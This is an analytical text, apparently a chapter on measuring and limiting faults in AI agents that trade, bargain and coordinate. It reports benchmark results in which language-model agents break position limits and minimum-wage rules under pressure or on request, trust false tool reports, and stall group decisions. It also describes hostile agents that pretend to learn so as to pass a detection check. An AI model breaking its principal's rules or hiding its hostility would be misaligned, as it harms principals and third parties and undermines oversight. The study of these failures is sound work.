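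Behaviour over several rounds is a better clue to whether an agent is weak or hostile. On one set of mathematics problems, the weak agents' accuracy rose from 43% to 60% as they saw other agents' answers, while the hostile agents were designed not to learn. An observer could therefore check which agents improve when others correct them. But the observer would mistake an agent with a lasting bug, such as a unit error, for a hostile one, and a clever attacker could pass the check by pretending to learn.

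Agents that seem to be conspiring may instead share a bug. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, simulated faulty workers by inserting advertisements into their answers and changing numbers at random. A random change to a number could easily be a bug, while an advertisement suggests a motive. They also included evaluators that gave these answers 100 points and honest ones zero. The evaluators look like conspirators, but if they all ran the same software, one sign error could make them all reward bad answers and punish good ones. An investigator could test this by giving an evaluator new answers from agents it has no reason to favour. A sign error would still reverse the scores, but a conspirator would have no reason to reverse them.

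## Estimating how often agents make mistakes and what they cost

Every model of error described so far needs numbers, such as the chance of a slip, the share of agents with a particular bug, or the largest number of agents that could be faulty at once. Records of past failures rarely provide them. Khan's catalogue of budget overruns, for example, leaves out the runs that went well, so it can't be used to calculate how often overruns happen. Modellers usually have to estimate these numbers by running the agents in a simulation.

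### A measurement procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. Define a mistaken action precisely enough for a program to detect it. The definition can be a broken constraint, such as paying more than $100, or a payoff lower than that of the best available action.
2. Run the agent in a simulated market with the instructions, tools and memory that it will have in real use, and with the same code for reading its answers.
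3. Vary the stakes and the counterpart, one at a time.
4. For each decision, record whether the agent made a mistake, what it cost the principal and everyone else, whether the agent made it again at the next opportunity, and which other agents made it in the same situation.

A constraint is easy to check, but an agent can waste money without breaking one. If it pays $99 for something that another seller offers at $60, it stays within a $100 budget but overpays by $39. Comparing payoffs catches this, and it is practical in a simulation because the modeller knows what each action would have earned. The comparison should use expected payoffs, so that bad luck does not count as a mistake. Neither definition identifies the cause, so the modeller still has to check whether a losing action came from a fault or a goal.

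A modeler can measure persistence by comparing the error rate just after an error with the overall rate. If agents err in 1% of decisions overall, the rate just after an error is 1% when errors are independent and 100% when they all come from the 1% of agents that always err. To measure overlap, the modeler can compare how often two agents err in the same situation with the product of their error rates, which is how often both would err if their errors were independent.

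Each model of error needs a different part of this record:

| Model of error | What the modeller has to measure |
|---|---|
| Fixed tremble | The overall error rate |
| Quantal response | The error rate at several stakes, and the expected payoff of every available action |
| Faulty type | The share of agents with the fault, how often it makes them err, and how often working agents make the same mistake |
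| Shared fault | How often agents err together, and which components they share |
| Byzantine fault | The largest number of agents likely to be faulty at once |

### Eight models in five economic settings

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, November 2026) reports tests of eight language models on 828 cases in five settings: managing a portfolio, quoting prices as a market maker, advising and lending to clients, setting wages, and setting prices on an online platform. The models act by calling software tools, and a program checks most of the rules by comparing the numbers in those calls with a limit. In one case, a company's draft plan pays new staff 2,180 yuan a month on probation, below the legal minimum of 2,320. The small model Qwen2.5-7B raised the wage to exactly 2,320, so the program recorded no violation.

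The cases come in three versions, or intent settings, which differ in where the pressure to break the rule comes from:

- *Spontaneous.* The agent has a performance target, but nobody asks it to break a rule.
- *User-requested.* The user explicitly asks for the violation.
- *Pressured by someone else.* The user's request is legitimate, but another character, such as a manager or a client, pushes the agent towards a violation.

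Each run ends in a violation, a compliant action or no action. The violation rate is

violations / (violations + compliant actions),

so it leaves out runs in which the agent did nothing. This choice can change the result a great deal. When users asked the model GLM-5 to set an illegal wage, it took no action in 71% of runs, and it broke the law in 57% of the rest. Counting inaction as compliance would reduce the rate to 17%, and counting it as a violation would raise it to 88%. The 17% predicts how often an illegal wage results from such a request, while the 57% describes what GLM-5 does once it acts. Neither includes the cost to a principal whose agent does nothing. In another group of cases, GLM-5 took no action in 92% of runs, so its violation rate of 33% rests on very few decisions.

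Overall violation rates ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. These averages depend on the mix of cases, and the models differed far more on individual rules. One rule, the position limit, caps how much of a fund an agent may put into a single risky asset:

| Model | Position limit, spontaneous | Position limit, target out of reach | Minimum wage, spontaneous | Minimum wage, user-requested |
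|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 100% | 0% | 44% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 90% | 0% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 90% | 7% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

No model breached the position limit when users explicitly asked it to, so on this rule the agents were safer with a bad instruction than with none. The pattern was reversed for the minimum wage. A modeller therefore can't measure one kind of pressure and assume the others are milder.

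The second column of results comes from a separate test over 30 periods, in which the agents kept their memory and their target rose every ten periods. All eight models obeyed the limit for the first ten periods. In the next ten, no permitted trade could reach the target, and seven models broke the limit in at least 90% of their decisions. In control runs with a fixed target, none of them broke it. Testing GPT-5.4 only on single decisions would have given an estimated error rate of 2%, but the rate could jump to 100% as soon as its owner set a more ambitious target.

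Even for single decisions, the 2% is uncertain. The study's totals imply about 16 position-limit cases per intent setting, and Ling and colleagues ran each case three times, so 2% is roughly one violation in 48 runs. If those runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as 11%.

The scoring can also be wrong. Ling and colleagues used another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to judge three kinds of violation that depend on wording, such as using euphemisms for a loss. Its judgments matched people's on 89% of a sample of 92 decisions, but on only 77% of those about euphemisms, where it tended to miss violations.

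A violation is not always a mistaken action in the sense used here. An agent that sets an illegal wage because its principal asked for one is doing what the principal wants, although the principal may regret it if there is a fine. Spontaneous violations are more useful for estimating faults, but even these may come from a badly chosen target. To turn violation rates into costs, a modeller would have to add the fines and losses from each violation.

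### Agents that bargain badly

An earlier paper, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, June 2025), used prices to measure mistakes in negotiations among nine models, most of them now outdated. A buyer and a seller bargained for up to 30 rounds over real products such as cars and phones. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The instructions forbade the seller to sell below cost and the buyer to exceed its budget.

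The researchers tested each product at five budgets: 120% of the retail price, the retail price, the midpoint between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, and 80% of the wholesale cost. The lowest budget is a clever test, because no acceptable deal exists and any agreement is a mistake by at least one side. Over all five budgets, the models broke their limits in these shares of negotiations:

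| Model | Exceeded its budget as buyer | Sold below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

These averages cover all the budgets, but no buyer exceeded a budget at or above the retail price, so all the overspending came from the three lower ones. Since each budget had the same number of trials, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in about 20% of negotiations at those budgets. The rates also count negotiations that ended without a deal, so they understate how often an agent that rarely closes deals makes a mistake when it does close one. As a seller, GPT-4o-mini made fewer deals than average at every budget, so its rate of below-cost sales per completed deal was higher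 than 1.8%.

Two more measures cover losses within the budget. The overpayment rate is the share of completed deals above the retail price. Both DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never overpaid, but the other four sometimes did, mostly when they had the largest budget. Often the buyer had revealed its budget when the seller asked, and the seller had then raised its price to match. The deadlock rate is the share of negotiations that reached 30 rounds without an agreement or a refusal. Deadlocks were most common when weaker models had low budgets, as buyers kept asking for discounts after the seller had named its lowest price. Deadlocks waste computing time but don't lead to a bad purchase.

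The cost of weak bargaining also depends on the other party. The researchers compared 39 negotiations that every pairing of models completed. Against DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as a buyer, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less.

Those percentages are of the price, and the effect on profit can be much larger. One car in the data has a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. At the average discount that DeepSeek-R1 gave as a seller, 6.1%, the profit is about $3,750. At GPT-3.5's average discount of 17.4%, it is about $715, or 81% less. The procedure therefore records what each mistake costs the principal, as well as how far the price was from the ideal.

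Stronger models still bargain in predictable ways. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested six models in December 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each model bargained against itself 100 times, as both buyer and seller, with values that changed from game to game. The seller's opening offers clustered at round numbers, especially 50, even though its costs varied from 20 to 40. An agent that erred at random would spread its offers around the best one, but this bias is persistent, and the agents of two principals who use the same model are likely to share it.

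Ríos and colleagues also report *anchoring*, in which the first number mentioned has too much influence on the outcome. They expressed prices as a share of the gap between the two sides' values, and found that the opening offer and the final price had a correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. But this may overstate the effect, because both prices are measured against the same two values. A seller that always opened at 50 and a buyer that always settled at 45 would produce a strong correlation even if the opening offer had no influence. A better test would vary the opening offer by hand, keep the values fixed, and check whether the final price changes with the offer.

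The study also shows why testing agents at one set of stakes is not enough. When the buyer's value was only slightly above the seller's cost, sellers got more of the gain than buyers. Buyers got more once the gap reached about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini. A modeller who had tested only small gaps would have concluded that both models were better at selling than at buying.

### Injecting faults on purpose

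Natural faults can take a long time to appear, so engineers often insert faults deliberately, a method called *fault injection*. The method is popular because it makes failures controllable and repeatable, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026). The simplest design runs the same task twice, once normally and once with a fault, and compares the results. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses such pairs to measure the effect of giving a tool one wrong input.

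The injected fault should last as long as the fault it represents. Changing one message imitates a tremble. Imitating a faulty type requires a defect that stays in place. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) does this by corrupting one of the numbers inside a language model for the whole run. Putting the same defect into several agents can imitate a shared fault.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, used injection to produce failures in bulk, so that they could train models to identify which agent had caused a failure. Their method has three steps:

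1. Collect tasks that a team of agents completes correctly, with the randomness in its language model turned off.
2. Repeat each task while a second language model interferes with chosen agents. It either changes what an agent reads or replaces what the agent writes. It works from a list of 14 kinds of error, such as withholding information or skipping a check, which other researchers had drawn up from more than 150 real failures.
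3. Keep the run if the team now fails, and label it with the errors that were inserted.

This produced 9,533 failed runs with an average of 2.6 errors each. The share of attempts that made the team fail ranged from 34% in a system called DyLAN to 77% in one where agents debate each other. We can't tell from these figures which system is sturdier, because Kong and colleagues corrupted different numbers of agents in each. MacNet failed in 51% of attempts with an average of 3.6 of its four agents corrupted, while Magentic-One failed in 55% with one of its five corrupted.

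Injection measures what a fault does once it occurs, but not how often it occurs. The rate at which a fault makes the system fail is

(rate of the fault) × (chance that the fault causes a failure).

If a fault occurs in one run in 1,000 and causes a failure 34% of the time, the system fails about once in 3,000 runs. *AEGIS* estimates only how often a fault causes a failure. Its data can't be used to estimate how often faults occur naturally, because its 14 kinds of fault appear about equally often by design and it discards every run in which the team recovered.

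Injected faults may also differ from real ones. Kong and colleagues found that the text of their injected failures resembled two collections of real failures about as closely as those collections resembled each other, but similar text can have different causes. Training on the injected failures raised one model's score for naming the faulty agent from 36 to 77 out of 100 on other injected failures, but only from 50 to 51 on real ones. On real failures, its score for naming the kind of error rose more, from 2 to 10. With longer training, results kept improving on injected failures but got worse on real ones, which suggests that the model was learning the style of the injected text.

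*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) warns that an injected fault can fit the surrounding code perfectly yet be unrepresentative of real defects. More basically, researchers can inject only the faults they think of, and they probably wouldn't have thought of Knight Capital's.

The failure rate in an injection test can depend on the design of the tool as well as on the agent. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had a booking tool report that it had changed a reservation when it had not. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those runs it never saw any evidence against the report, in 27 it saw the evidence only after acting, and in only 17 had it seen the evidence beforehand. In a related test, removing a reminder to look at the reservation again raised the number of agents that relied on the report from 76 of 115 to all 115.

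### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and for large n it is close to 3/n:

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

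One failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%, and getting it back to 1% takes about 473 runs in total with no second failure. If somebody repairs the fault, the count should restart from zero, because the repaired program is a different one and the repair may have introduced a new fault.

Testing cannot establish very low failure rates. Showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, as some life-critical systems require, would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered whether other evidence, such as good engineering practice, could make up for the missing testing. They concluded that combining evidence helps, but not enough to establish such low rates.

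How much a clean test record proves also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a harmful task with four steps and an agent that has failed all ten of its test attempts at each step. They calculate, with 97.5% confidence, how many attempts the agent could make in use while its chance of completing the task stays below 1%. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. An agent that keeps its progress therefore needs much more testing than one that starts over.

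### Rare losses that outweigh common ones

Suppose an agent loses $1 in 5% of its decisions and $10,000 in one decision in 10,000. The small mistakes cost an average of 5 cents per decision, and the large ones cost $1. The large mistakes make up about 95% of the total cost but only about one in 500 mistakes. A test of 300 decisions has a 97% chance of including no large mistakes, in which case the modeller will estimate the cost at about 5 cents per decision instead of $1.05.

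A safer calculation multiplies the upper bound on the failure rate by the largest possible loss. If that loss is L, then after n clean runs the average cost of unseen failures could be as high as

3L/n.

With L at $10,000 and 300 runs, this is $100 per decision. The modeller can reduce it to $1 by doing 30,000 runs or by capping each loss at $100.

The modeller also has to decide what counts as one loss. Knight Capital's four million bad trades had a single cause, so they are one loss of over $460 million, not four million independent losses of about $115 each. Treating the trades as independent would make the total look very predictable, when it depended on whether one fault occurred and how long the firm took to stop it.

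### Why repeated runs are weak evidence about a shared fault

The bounds above assume independent runs, but runs of the same program on the same case tend to end the same way. *LEAF* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, gave tasks that had gone wrong to fresh copies of the same model. Two copies got the same result in 54 of 60 pairs with Claude Opus 5.5 and in 52 of 72 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of these matches would have happened by chance, but a second run adds less information than a new case.

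By the same reasoning as for correlated forecasters, if a test runs each case m times and the results for one case have correlation r, then n runs are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. Running 30 cases ten times each gives 300 runs, but with a correlation of 0.8 they are worth only about 37, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 8% instead of 1%. *FIRE* (2026) avoids this error by averaging the attempts at each task and treating the task as the unit of evidence.

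Shared random numbers cause the same problem. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) tested models under many conditions with a tool programmed to fail at random. At the three lowest failure rates, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the tool never failed in 90 sets of 50 trials. If independent, those 4,500 trials would produce about 2.4 failures on average, with a 9% chance of none. But the 30 sets at each rate shared a random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. If all 30 therefore followed the same schedule, there were only 50 independent draws at each rate, or 150 in total, and the chance of no failures was 92%.

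A shared fault is even harder to rule out. Suppose a program has a 1% chance of containing a fault that appears in only one situation in 1,000. A program with the fault has a 74% chance of passing 300 random tests, so passing them all lowers the probability of the fault only from 1% to 0.74%. The tests do show that the program fails in fewer than about 1% of situations. But if 1,000 principals use the program and the rare situation is one that affects them all at once, such as a market crash, all 1,000 agents may fail together.

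Multiplying error rates from separate tests hides this danger. In an example by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, every attempt in a run succeeds if a hidden condition holds and fails if it doesn't. If the condition holds in 1% of runs, separate tests of two steps will each find a success rate of 1%. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both steps succeed in the same run, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

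Running one program many times does not show how common a fault is among different programs. If 300 agents all use the same model, they are a sample of one for this purpose. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of programs have a given fault, a tester would need about 300 independently developed programs, and there are not that many independent leading language models.

A more practical approach is to create the situations in which a shared fault might appear. If 1% of orders carry a special flag, 300 random tests will include only about three of them. But if 300 different tests of flagged orders all pass, they put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate among such orders, and therefore a bound of 1 in 10,000 on their contribution to the overall failure rate. Random testing would need about 30,000 runs to set that bound. This reduction in runs depends on knowing which situations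 to test, so it helps to list every flag, fallback and rarely used routine in the program before choosing the cases.

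## Designing rules and limits that hold when agents are faulty

Testing cannot rule out every fault, so whoever sets the rules of a system has to assume that some of its agents will be faulty. The rules affect how much damage those agents do and who bears it.

### What dominant strategies protect

If a mechanism gives every agent a dominant strategy, a working agent can follow it without predicting anyone else's faults. The modeller can also predict what the working agents will do without knowing how often the others fail.

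But dominant strategies do not protect the faulty agent or the quality of the outcome, as the unit error in the second-price auction showed.

A similar problem arises when agents compete to do a job. Suppose a buyer values the completion of a task at 100 and assigns the task to the agent that reports the lowest cost, paying it the second-lowest reported cost. Reporting the true cost is then a dominant strategy. If agent A's cost is 10 and agent B's is 40, A gets the job and the buyer pays 40. But suppose A completes only half of its tasks and B completes 90%. B would create an average value of 90 − 40 = 50, compared with 50 − 10 = 40 for A, but A still gets the job because the winner depends only on reported costs, not reliability.

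### Paying agents for results

In *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) look for rules that account for reliability when each agent privately knows its cost and its chance of success. Simply asking the agents for this information does not work. For example, if the buyer picks whichever agent claims the highest chance of success and pays it a fixed sum on completion, an agent with no costs should always claim 100%.

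Their solution makes the payment depend on what actually happens. Each agent reports a cost c and a chance of success p, and the buyer gives the task to the agent with the highest expected value, pV − c, where V is the value of the completed task. The winner receives

V × μ − W,

where μ is 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it fails, and W is the highest expected value that any other agent offered (or zero if none offered a positive value).

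In the example, B offers 50 and A offers 40, so B wins and W is 40. B receives 100 − 40 = 60 if it succeeds and pays a fine of 40 if it fails. Its principal's expected gain is

0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 − 40 = 10,

which is exactly the amount by which B's expected value exceeds A's. As in a second-price auction, B's report affects whether it wins but not the terms it gets, so telling the truth is a dominant strategy.

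Now suppose that B has a bug it does not know about, and its true chance of success is 70%. It still reports 90% and wins, but its principal's expected gain becomes 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 40 − 40 = −10. B now creates an average value of only 30, so A was the better choice. The table compares this with what would have happened if B had known about the bug:

| Expected payoff | B's chance is 90%, as reported | B's chance is 70%, but it reports 90% | B's chance is 70%, as reported |
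|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that does the task | B | B | A |
| B's principal | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| A's principal | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Buyer | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 40 |

The buyer keeps 40 whether B succeeds or fails, because the fine makes up for the missing work. It also does better than it would have if B had known about the bug, much as the seller gained from the unit error in the second-price auction. B's principal loses 10, and A's principal misses out on the 10 it would have made.

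An agent that misjudges itself can therefore report honestly and still lose money. Porter and colleagues assume that agents know their own reliability. They leave agents that act against their own interests to future work, and warn that even modeling them reasonably is hard. But their payment rule gives B's owner a strong reason to look for the bug. If B completed only 70 of its last 100 tasks, the owner should notice and report 70%.

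Removing the fine would encourage agents to lie about their chance of success. If B received 60 for success and nothing for failure, an agent with a cost of 40 and a 70% chance of success would expect to gain 0.7 × 60 − 40 = 2 from winning. It would have a reason to claim 90%, even though A would do the job better.

Porter and colleagues propose a gentler rule for cases where the buyer can check each agent's actual cost afterwards. The buyer refunds that cost and gives each agent a small share of the total value created, which is negative if the task fails. With a share of 10%, B's principal gains 6 after a success and loses 4 after a failure. The unknown bug reduces the principal's expected gain from 5 to 3 but doesn't turn it into a loss. The buyer now bears most of the damage, as its expected payoff drops from 40 to 24.

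### When one agent's work depends on another's

These guarantees weaken when tasks interact. Suppose a buyer needs two tasks done and gains 3 if both succeed and nothing otherwise. Only one agent can do each task, and both agents always succeed and have no costs. Since the project fails if either agent is missing, the payment rule gives each of them 3, and the buyer pays 6 for something worth 3. Porter and colleagues prove that no mechanism can always keep the buyer from overpaying while also keeping truth-telling dominant, choosing the best agents and never making a truthful agent expect a loss.

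Faults cause a more serious problem when one agent cannot start until another has finished. In an example from the paper, a delivery worth 20 can go by a two-stage route or a direct one. Agent 1 handles the first stage and agent 2 the second. Each attempt at a stage costs the agent 1 and succeeds half the time. Agent 1 also controls the direct route, which costs 1 and works only 10% of the time.

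The two-stage route is better on average, so the mechanism chooses it. Agent 2 receives 18 if the delivery arrives and pays 2 if it doesn't, for an expected gain of 2.5. But if agent 1 has a bug that makes it fail the first stage every time, agent 2 never gets to attempt the second stage and pays 2 on every delivery. Agent 2 would do better to claim it can't do the job, so that the mechanism chooses the direct route.

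Agent 2 therefore has to consider agent 1's faults, which a dominant strategy was supposed to make unnecessary. Porter and colleagues prove that, in general, no mechanism can restore dominant strategies in this setting while still choosing the best plan and ensuring that truthful agents expect no loss. They offer a rule with a weaker guarantee, under which telling the truth is optimal as long as the other agents' reports are true. That condition fails when an honest agent has an unknown bug, because its report is then false.

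A crash is easier to handle if it happens while the agents are still working out the result. *A System for Distributed Mechanisms* (2007) describes a platform in which every player's computer runs the same calculation. If one crashes after sending its information, the others can still determine the decision and the payments.

### Limits outside the agent

Payment rules influence an agent through its incentives, so they cannot stop an agent that responds to them wrongly. A hard limit can. Different limits suit different faults:

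| Limit | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a single action | One large mistake, such as Lobstar Wilde's gift | Small mistakes that the agent repeats |
| Cap on total spending or holdings | Repeated small mistakes | Mistakes that stay below the total |
| Confirmation by a person above a threshold | Large mistakes that a person would recognise | Small mistakes, or ones that look normal |
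| Automatic stop after repeated failures | Loops | A single action that nobody can reverse |

Knight Capital's router shows why limiting the size of each action is not enough. The router traded only about 100 shares at a time, so no reasonable limit on order size would have caught it. But its unwanted positions grew by more than $2 million a second on average, so the account's $2 million limit would have stopped it almost at once if that limit could have blocked orders.

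A limit should also work independently of the fault it guards against. The bidder with the unit error values an item at 1,000 dimes ($100). If its own code checks the bid against a cap of 1,000 dimes, the bid passes, and the auction reads it as $1,000. A separate program that checks outgoing bids against a cap of $100 would block it.

American law requires limits of this kind for stock trading. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that give their customers this access. According to the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), these firms need controls reasonably designed to:

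- reject orders that would take a customer or the firm itself over a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- reject orders whose price or size is outside appropriate limits, either individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates;
- block orders that break rules which apply before trading, and restrict access to people the firm has authorised;
- send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

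The firm must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. It may delegate some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker or dealer, but it cannot delegate the financial limits, so a fault in a customer's trading program should not be able to disable those limits. The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

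The rule does not set the thresholds, so each firm has to choose its own, and a badly chosen threshold can do more harm than the errors it prevents.

### What a cap saves and what it blocks

Suppose that one of an agent's purchases in 10,000 contains an error that would waste $10,000. Among its valid purchases, 1% exceed $500 and 0.2% exceed $2,000, and blocking one of these costs the principal $50 on average. A person can review a purchase for $5 and catches 90% of the errors. The average cost per purchase is then:

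| Rule | Cost of errors | Cost of blocking or reviewing valid purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $1.00 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Reject anything above $500 | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Reject anything above $2,000 | $0 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Ask a person about anything above $500 | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.15 |

If errors were ten times rarer, having no limit would cost only 10 cents per purchase. The $500 cap would then do more harm than good, and asking a person would be the best choice, at about 6 cents.

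The higher cap looks good here because all the errors are huge. A bug that multiplies every price by ten would get past it on anything that should cost less than $200. When valid purchases and errors overlap in size, any cap must block some valid purchases or allow some errors. Asking a person to approve purchases avoids this trade-off if the person pays attention, but a reviewer who sees 100 valid purchases for every error may start approving everything.

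The principal can apply a cap to past orders to estimate how many valid purchases it would block. The savings are harder to estimate because large errors are rare. But even if nobody knows the error rate, a cap reduces the largest possible loss, including from failures that haven't been seen yet.

An automatic stop involves a similar choice. If a working agent's attempts at a step fail 10% of the time, independently, a rule that stops it after three failures in a row will interrupt about one step in 1,000 unnecessarily. Allowing five failures reduces this to one in 100,000. Even with that higher limit, the agent that made 15,000 calls over a corrupted accounting record would have stopped after spending about $16.50 instead of about $50,000.

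Stopping is not always safe. A trading program that stops after buying one asset but before selling another to offset the risk may leave its principal exposed to that risk. The designer therefore has to decide what the agent should do before it stops and who takes over afterwards.

### Rules for agents that have to agree

Caps do little against an agent that causes harm by preventing a decision. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* reports experiments in which a professor's agent had to arrange a half-hour meeting with teaching assistants who had few free slots in common. In some runs, one assistant's agent was the deliberate staller described earlier, which promptly answered every proposal with an excuse. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4, except in some groups where one agent, usually the professor's, ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

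| Messages | Assistants | GPT-5.4 only, no staller | GPT-5.4 only, one staller | With Claude, no staller | With Claude, one staller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 3 | 70% | 20% | 100% | 40% |
| Private | 5 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| Group | 3 | 90% | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| Group | 5 | 60% | 10% | 80% | 50% |

Each percentage is the success rate over only ten runs, and the test of success differed slightly with and without a staller, so small differences mean little. But a fall from 90% to 0% is much too large to be chance.

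The groups failed in different ways. With GPT-5.4 alone, the professor's agent often booked a meeting with the assistants who were available, then cancelled it when the staller objected. With Claude, it often booked nothing and waited for the professor to decide whether to go ahead. The paper traces both failures to the instructions, which did not specify how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting.

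It therefore proposes that agents agree on such rules before they start. A *quorum*, or minimum attendance, of four out of five would let the meeting go ahead despite one staller, as long as the other four had a free slot in common. The same rule would work if the fifth agent meant no harm but had a broken calendar connection that marked every hour as busy. However, the group will sometimes leave out somebody with a real scheduling conflict.

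Agents also need a rule for when to stop talking. In a simpler task, with one student, one professor and no staller, the GPT-5.4 agents exchanged an average of about 160 messages per run. After they had booked the meeting, they kept thanking each other and acknowledging the thanks.

The paper places these rules within a larger design called a social harness, software that manages an agent's dealings with other agents. The harness signs outgoing messages so that nobody can impersonate another agent, and keeps a record that nobody can secretly alter. It also checks whether the sender of an incoming message has the authority to make its request. For actions an agent cannot undo, the group would agree on who speaks next before any agent starts writing a message. Otherwise, an agent might cancel an appointment while writing a reply to a proposal the others have already dropped.

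The experiments tested existing tools rather than this design, so they are stronger evidence that shared rules are needed than that these particular rules would work. Taking turns and checking every message would both slow the agents down. The design also needs a way to skip an agent that never finishes its turn, or a crash could block the group as effectively as an agent that stalls.

### Cancelling erroneous trades

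When prevention fails, a market can sometimes cancel the resulting trades. IOSCO's *Policies on Error Trades* (2005), a consultation paper from the international association of securities regulators, describes a software failure in December 2003. One customer's orders for shares in Corinthian Colleges got caught in a loop and went out to several markets. Nasdaq halted trading in the stock for about an hour and cancelled every trade reported to it during the previous 12 minutes.

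Cancelling erroneous trades limits the faulty agent's loss and removes false prices that other agents might act on. But it can harm agents that did nothing wrong. Someone might buy shares from a faulty agent for $30 each and immediately resell them for $40. If the exchange cancels only the first trade, that person still owes the shares to the second buyer and may have to pay $40 or more each to replace them. IOSCO accepts that an exchange may therefore prefer to let erroneous trades stand, both for certainty and to encourage users to take care.

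Cancelling erroneous trades can greatly weaken an owner's incentive to test an agent. Suppose a $1,000 test would remove a 1% chance of an erroneous trade that loses $200,000. The test saves the owner $2,000 on average, so it is worth doing. If the exchange would cancel 90% of such trades, the test saves the owner only $200 on average, and a selfish owner will skip it.

Easy cancellation also invites false claims. Consider a trade that is equally likely to gain or lose $10. If the owner can cancel it after seeing the result by blaming a bug, the trade is worth $5 on average instead of nothing, at the other party's expense. Nasdaq's undated *Clearly Erroneous Transaction Guidance* therefore warned that a firm's claim to have made a mistake might not be enough on its own. ICMA's *ERCC Recommendations Error trade cancellation*, written for a bond-market association, would allow cancellation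 only for incorrect execution, such as typing too many zeroes, and not for a poor trading decision. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model that misreads the rules and then reasons carefully from its mistake.

Exchanges avoid much of this difficulty by looking at the price instead of the cause. Under Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2022), a firm normally has 30 minutes to ask for a review. For trades before or after normal market hours, the main test is how far the price was from the last sale:

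| Last sale price | Difference needed for cancellation outside market hours |
|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 20% |
| $25.01 to $50 | 10% |
| Above $50 | 6% |

If a share last sold for $40, Nasdaq can cancel a purchase at $44 but not one at $43.99, so a slightly worse mistake can cost the program's owner much less. This price rule also doesn't cover a program that buys 1,000 times too many shares at ordinary prices. To discourage weak claims, Nasdaq charges $250 for each unsuccessful complaint after the first two in a month.

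Nasdaq no longer reviews most trades made during market hours. A separate system already prevents trades outside a band around recent prices, and MIAX (2022), another exchange operator, reports that traders wanted certainty that trades inside the band would stand. Nasdaq can still review trades in special cases, such as when a technical failure lets a trade through outside the band.

CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, refuses to review trades within a set price range, so that traders remain accountable for their orders. When it does cancel a trade or adjust its price, the party responsible for the error can be liable for the losses that the change causes others. This liability restores much of the owner's incentive to test its software, because cancelling a trade no longer shifts the cost of the error to others.

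### Unexpected actions under the UNCITRAL model law

Many agents make deals outside an exchange, where no rulebook defines an erroneous price. In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, approved a model law on automated contracting that countries can use as a template for their own legislation. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes a program's actions to the person who uses the program, even if those actions were unexpected.

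Article 8 provides an exception. The other party cannot rely on a program's action if two conditions hold:

1. The program's user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

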